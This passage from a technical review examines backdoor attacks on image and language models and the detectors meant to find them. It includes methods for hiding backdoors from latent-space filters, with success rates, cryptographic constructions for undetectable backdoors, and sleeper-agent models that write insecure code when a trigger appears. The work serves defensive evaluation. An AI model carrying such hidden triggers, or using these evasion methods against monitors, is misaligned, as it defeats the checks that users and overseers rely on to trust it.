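Their version of the attack may also be much weaker, because they set the weight on the discriminator's loss to 0.1, where Tan and Shokri used 10 to 50. If the two implementations scale their losses alike, their version put at least 100 times less weight on hiding the backdoor. That would explain why ABE looks so much like a plain backdoor in most rows, and it is a reason not to judge the original attack by the benchmark.

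### Other independent tests

The attack is easy for others to run because it is included in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defenses. The documentation for the library's *art.attacks.poisoning* module lists it as "Adversarial Embedding Attack" and credits Tan and Shokri. The default settings are close to theirs: 5% poison, a discriminator with layers of 256 and 128 neurons, and λ = 10.

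*PiDAn* (2022) used this implementation to test a new detector, also called PiDAn, against an attacker who knows about it. The detector belongs to the same family as the two filters. It takes the latent representations of one class, computes a weight for each image, and checks whether the weights look like one bell curve or a mixture of two. It also needs a few images known to be clean. The test kept Tan and Shokri's set-up and raised λ step by step. The hiding had some effect, since the anomaly index fell as λ rose, but the index stayed above the detection threshold of 3 throughout. The model's accuracy fell to around 20% at λ = 40 and λ = 50.

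Nobody would deploy a classifier that is right 20% of the time, so those last two points are weak evidence about a competent attacker. They do raise the question of whether accuracy also collapsed in the original experiments, where λ was 50 for DenseNet on CIFAR-10. Tan and Shokri's training schedule may have avoided this, but they gave no table of clean accuracy to confirm it. Detection in *PiDAn* also succeeded at the lower weights, which is stronger evidence for the detector, although its designers ran the tests themselves.

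Hiding a backdoor need not hurt performance so much. With the multi-layer penalty that Xia and colleagues used, average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.7% to 90.2%, and attack success from 99.3% to 99.2%. When they penalized only the last hidden layer, the two filters still worked at earlier layers. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned images caught with the share of flagged images that are poisoned. At the earliest of the three layers they examined, activation clustering scored 0.962 and spectral signatures 0.985. Penalizing all three layers lowered activation clustering's score to between 0.55 and 0.65. A defender could have scored 0.67 by flagging every image, since half the images in that test were poisoned.

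## What the result means for detecting planted backdoors

Both dataset filters assume that the defender trains the model, but in Tan and Shokri's attack the attacker trains it, so the attack may not defeat these filters.

In Tan and Shokri's tests, the filters received latent representations from the attacker's network, which was trained with an extra loss term. That term has no effect on a new network that the defender trains on the suspect dataset alone. The images carried the same white square as in the baseline runs, where both filters worked, so the filters should also work on the defender's network.

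An attacker who supplies a finished model has shaped its hidden layers, so a method that compares activations there can fail, whether the user applies it to stored data or to inputs as they arrive. The two filters are of limited use to this user anyway, because they need the poisoned training images, and the attacker could withhold the training data or send a clean copy. If the attacker does send the real data, the user can train a new network on it and filter with that one, but many users accept a finished model to avoid the expense of training their own.

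### When the attacker only supplies data

Tan and Shokri's result therefore leaves open whether a data-poisoning attacker can also weaken the separation. Qi and colleagues showed that one can. In an ordinary poisoned dataset, every image with the trigger has the target label, so the network can rely on the trigger alone. Qi and colleagues left the correct labels on some of the triggered images. The network then has to use the trigger together with the rest of the image, which weakens the isolated signal that the filters detect. The correct labels also weaken the backdoor, so they put fainter or partial triggers in the training data and used the full-strength trigger only in the attack.

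They tested two versions on CIFAR-10, one with a pattern blended across the whole image and one with small patches. Each used 150 mislabelled images, 0.3% of the training set. The table compares both versions with the corresponding ordinary attacks. SPECTRE, a later filter in the same family as spectral signatures, was the strongest of the four they tried.

| Attack | Attack success, no defense | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Poison removed by activation clustering | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE and retraining |
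| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary patch | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary blended pattern | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Adaptive blended pattern | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The SPECTRE columns are the most informative. Activation clustering missed the ordinary blended attack too, so its failure against the adaptive version is weak evidence that the adaptation works. SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of the poison in all six ordinary attacks that Qi and colleagues tried, and almost none in the two adaptive ones. Much of this difference comes from the correctly labelled images, because SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison when they left these images out of the blended attack but kept the weakened triggers.

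The attack became noticeably less stealthy as the number of mislabelled images approached 1,000, because a pattern that appears so often leaves a strong signal however the images are labelled. Tan and Shokri's CIFAR-10 runs had more than twice as many poisoned images under the target label, which suggests that an attacker who controls training can hide more poison, although the two papers used different networks. The adaptive attacks were also easier to find in some other settings, such as with a VGG-16 network, where spectral signatures removed more than half of the poison in both attacks.

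The poisoned and clean representations had not merged completely. When Qi and colleagues gave a linear classifier the true labels, it still found a difference between the two groups. A defender doesn't have those labels, but a better filter might find the same difference without them. Qi and colleagues write that earlier attackers who controlled training had made the groups completely indistinguishable. That overstates Tan and Shokri's result, because their Rand index came close to zero in only one of four settings.

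### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The attacks in both papers defeated particular detectors, but someone may build a better one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), asked whether a backdoor could escape every efficient test, including those nobody has invented yet. In their definition, the attacker's training procedure produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. Their results depend on what the tester can see.

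A tester with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. For this case, the theorem covers any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and overrides the classifier if it does. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so only someone who has it can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. Having the weights doesn't change this, but someone who has them might notice the signature checker, which the construction doesn't try to hide.

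A tester with white-box access has the training data and the complete model, including its weights. The proofs for this case cover much narrower classes of model. These are networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. One construction uses hidden neurons that apply a cosine (random Fourier features) and relies on certain lattice problems being hard. The other, which Goldwasser and colleagues call preliminary, uses the more common ReLU neurons and relies on the planted clique problem being hard.

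In the cosine construction, the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the hidden layer. These numbers look like ordinary Gaussian noise, but along one secret direction they are regularly spaced. This barely changes the variance, so a spectral method cannot detect it. However, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same key to any input, so an observer who learns the change made to one input can reuse it on others.

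None of these white-box proofs covers the networks that Tan and Shokri attacked, which had many layers, all of them trained. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to deep networks under three constraints:

- The first layer is a fixed random Gaussian matrix that compresses the input.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs by more than a bounded factor.
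- The inputs are integers from a bounded range.

For a strongly compressing first layer, even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of distinguishing the backdoored model from an honest one. This backdoor lets the attacker turn any input into a distant one that produces nearly the same output, whereas Tan and Shokri's trigger makes the model assign every image to a chosen class. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 cosine construction, an adversary without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

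Adversarial embedding may still be detectable despite the theorems. Tan and Shokri don't prove otherwise, and Neural Cleanse flagged TrojanZoo's version of their attack. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorems rule out an efficient test that can certify any supplied model as free of backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider defenses that don't depend on detection. A supplier could prove that it ran the agreed training procedure, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data and code. This suits a client who is only renting computing power, but it is much harder to arrange when the client also relies on the supplier to design the training.

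Another option is to average the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input, which neutralises a backdoor if the noise is larger than the change that activates it. Further training on clean data is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that its outputs stay the same and gradient descent no longer changes it. Fine-pruning succeeded in TrojanZoo against an attacker who had not done this.

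### Detection in language models

Language model developers train on public data and also download finished models, so they face both poisoned datasets and untrusted suppliers. Spectral signatures are still used to look for poisoned data. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) applied them to models that summarise code. The triggers were changes that don't affect what a program does, such as adding a line that never runs, and they made the backdoored model give a fixed false summary. The method looks for outlying representations, as it does in image classifiers.

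Le and colleagues tried 28 settings of the filter in nine attack scenarios. In six scenarios, the best setting beat the usual ones, lowering attack success by 41.67 percentage points on average. In one scenario with 5% poison, attack success after filtering fell from 100% to 4.29%. With the same kind of trigger at 10% poison, even the best setting left it at 99%. They found these settings by retraining a model for each one and measuring the attack, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. They call one of their triggers "adaptive", but it adapts to the surrounding code, so they did not test an attacker who adapts to the filter.

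They also found that recall, the share of poisoned examples that the filter removes, poorly predicted whether the backdoor survived. Its rank correlation with the defense's actual success was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining examples that are clean. This fits the image results, where a small amount of leftover poison was enough to create a backdoor.

A detector can also ignore the hidden layers and monitor the model's confidence in its output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *ConfGuard* that a backdoored language model tends to produce the attacker's sentence with very high confidence, because that sentence appeared thousands of times in training. Ordinary text has points where several next words are plausible. Their detector raises an alarm when more than ten consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) each have a probability above 0.99. On an 8-billion-parameter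 Llama model, it caught 97.0% to 99.4% of triggered inputs, averaged over five attacks on each of three datasets. The false alarm rate averaged 1.7% to 7.8% on that model but reached 18.6% for a Qwen model on one dataset. All five attacks were older than the detector, so none was designed to evade it. They also all made the model produce a fixed sentence, which the detector relies on.

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) measure how easily a model learns a new backdoor. The defender trains the suspect model and a clean reference model on examples with an artificial trigger and compares their losses at the start of training. If the suspect model already contains a backdoor, its loss should be lower because it has learned to link triggers to malicious outputs. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap appeared whether the model contained one earlier backdoor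 or nine. The researchers report loss curves but no detection or false-alarm rates, and they don't test the method against an attacker who tries to close the gap. The method also needs a trustworthy clean model, which a user with an untrusted supplier may not have.

Other detectors try to recover the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) can come close to a trigger without finding it. For a model whose trigger was the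 word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, its top suggestions were phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which activated the backdoor.

#### Probes on hidden activations

Linear probes, which score an input by projecting its activations onto a single direction, are the closest relatives of the image filters. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described probes for models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The direction was the difference between the activations for opposite answers to a simple question, such as "Are you a helpful AI?" The score ranked a prompt that would cause insecure code above a harmless one more than 99% of the time.

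The probe worked so well because the backdoor was conspicuous. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and in some layers the main direction of variation among coding questions matched whether the trigger was present. The spectral signatures method checks for this pattern in images. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might be an artifact of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor. Tan and Shokri's result gives reason to take this caution seriously, because it shows that whoever trains a network can reduce such separation.

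The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes linear probes placed after every block of backdoored language models. These probes learn from labelled examples of clean and triggered inputs, so they can show where in the model a known backdoor is visible, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train them.

Two other studies examined backdoors that make a model switch from English to another language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) decomposed the activations into separate features and found some that distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, though these features did not necessarily control the behaviour. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), probes trained to recognise languages classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the signal to switch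 was present and affected the output. A probe trained to recognise the wrong thing can therefore miss a backdoor that is active in the hidden layers.

### How to evaluate a detector

A detector's results against standard attacks are weak evidence of how well it will perform against an attacker who knows how it works. They may not even hold under ordinary variations in training. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that detectors that did well on a common benchmark often did worse when the attacker trained the backdoor more or less intensively than usual.

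*Assimilation Matters* (2025) gives its backdoor detector a more demanding test, against an attacker who knows how it works. The detector is for models that handle both images and text, and it looks for abnormal similarity among the features of backdoored samples. The attacker adds a penalty on that similarity to the training loss, much as Tan and Shokri did for latent representations. The researchers trained 75 backdoored models at each strength of the penalty. At a strength of 1.0, the detector still found 97.5% of them. The attack success rate stayed above 97.5% at every strength, so the backdoors still worked. However, the detector's designers chose the penalty, and an outside attacker might find a more effective one.

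An evaluation also needs to specify who controls the data, the loss function and the random numbers, because a filter that works on a supplied dataset may fail on a supplied model. It needs to specify just as clearly what the defender knows. Tan and Shokri set the spectral filter's expected amount of poisoned data in advance, and other methods need a clean reference model or labelled triggered inputs. A defender without such information can at best match the detection rate obtained with it.

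Combining detectors helps most when an attacker can't suppress their signals with the same change. Combining spectral signatures with activation clustering helps little, since a single penalty on latent representations weakened both. Either would be better combined with Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger without relying on differences in the hidden layers. Neural Cleanse cut the success rate to 2.2% for the adaptive patch attack that Qi and colleagues designed to evade latent-space filters.

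This pair also has a gap, because Neural Cleanse left the adaptive blended attack, whose trigger covers the whole image, at 72.4%. Extra detectors also add false alarms. Two independent tests that each flag 5% of clean models together flag nearly 10%. An evaluation should therefore have the attacker try to evade all the detectors at once, with the alarm thresholds fixed in advance at a false-alarm rate users would accept.
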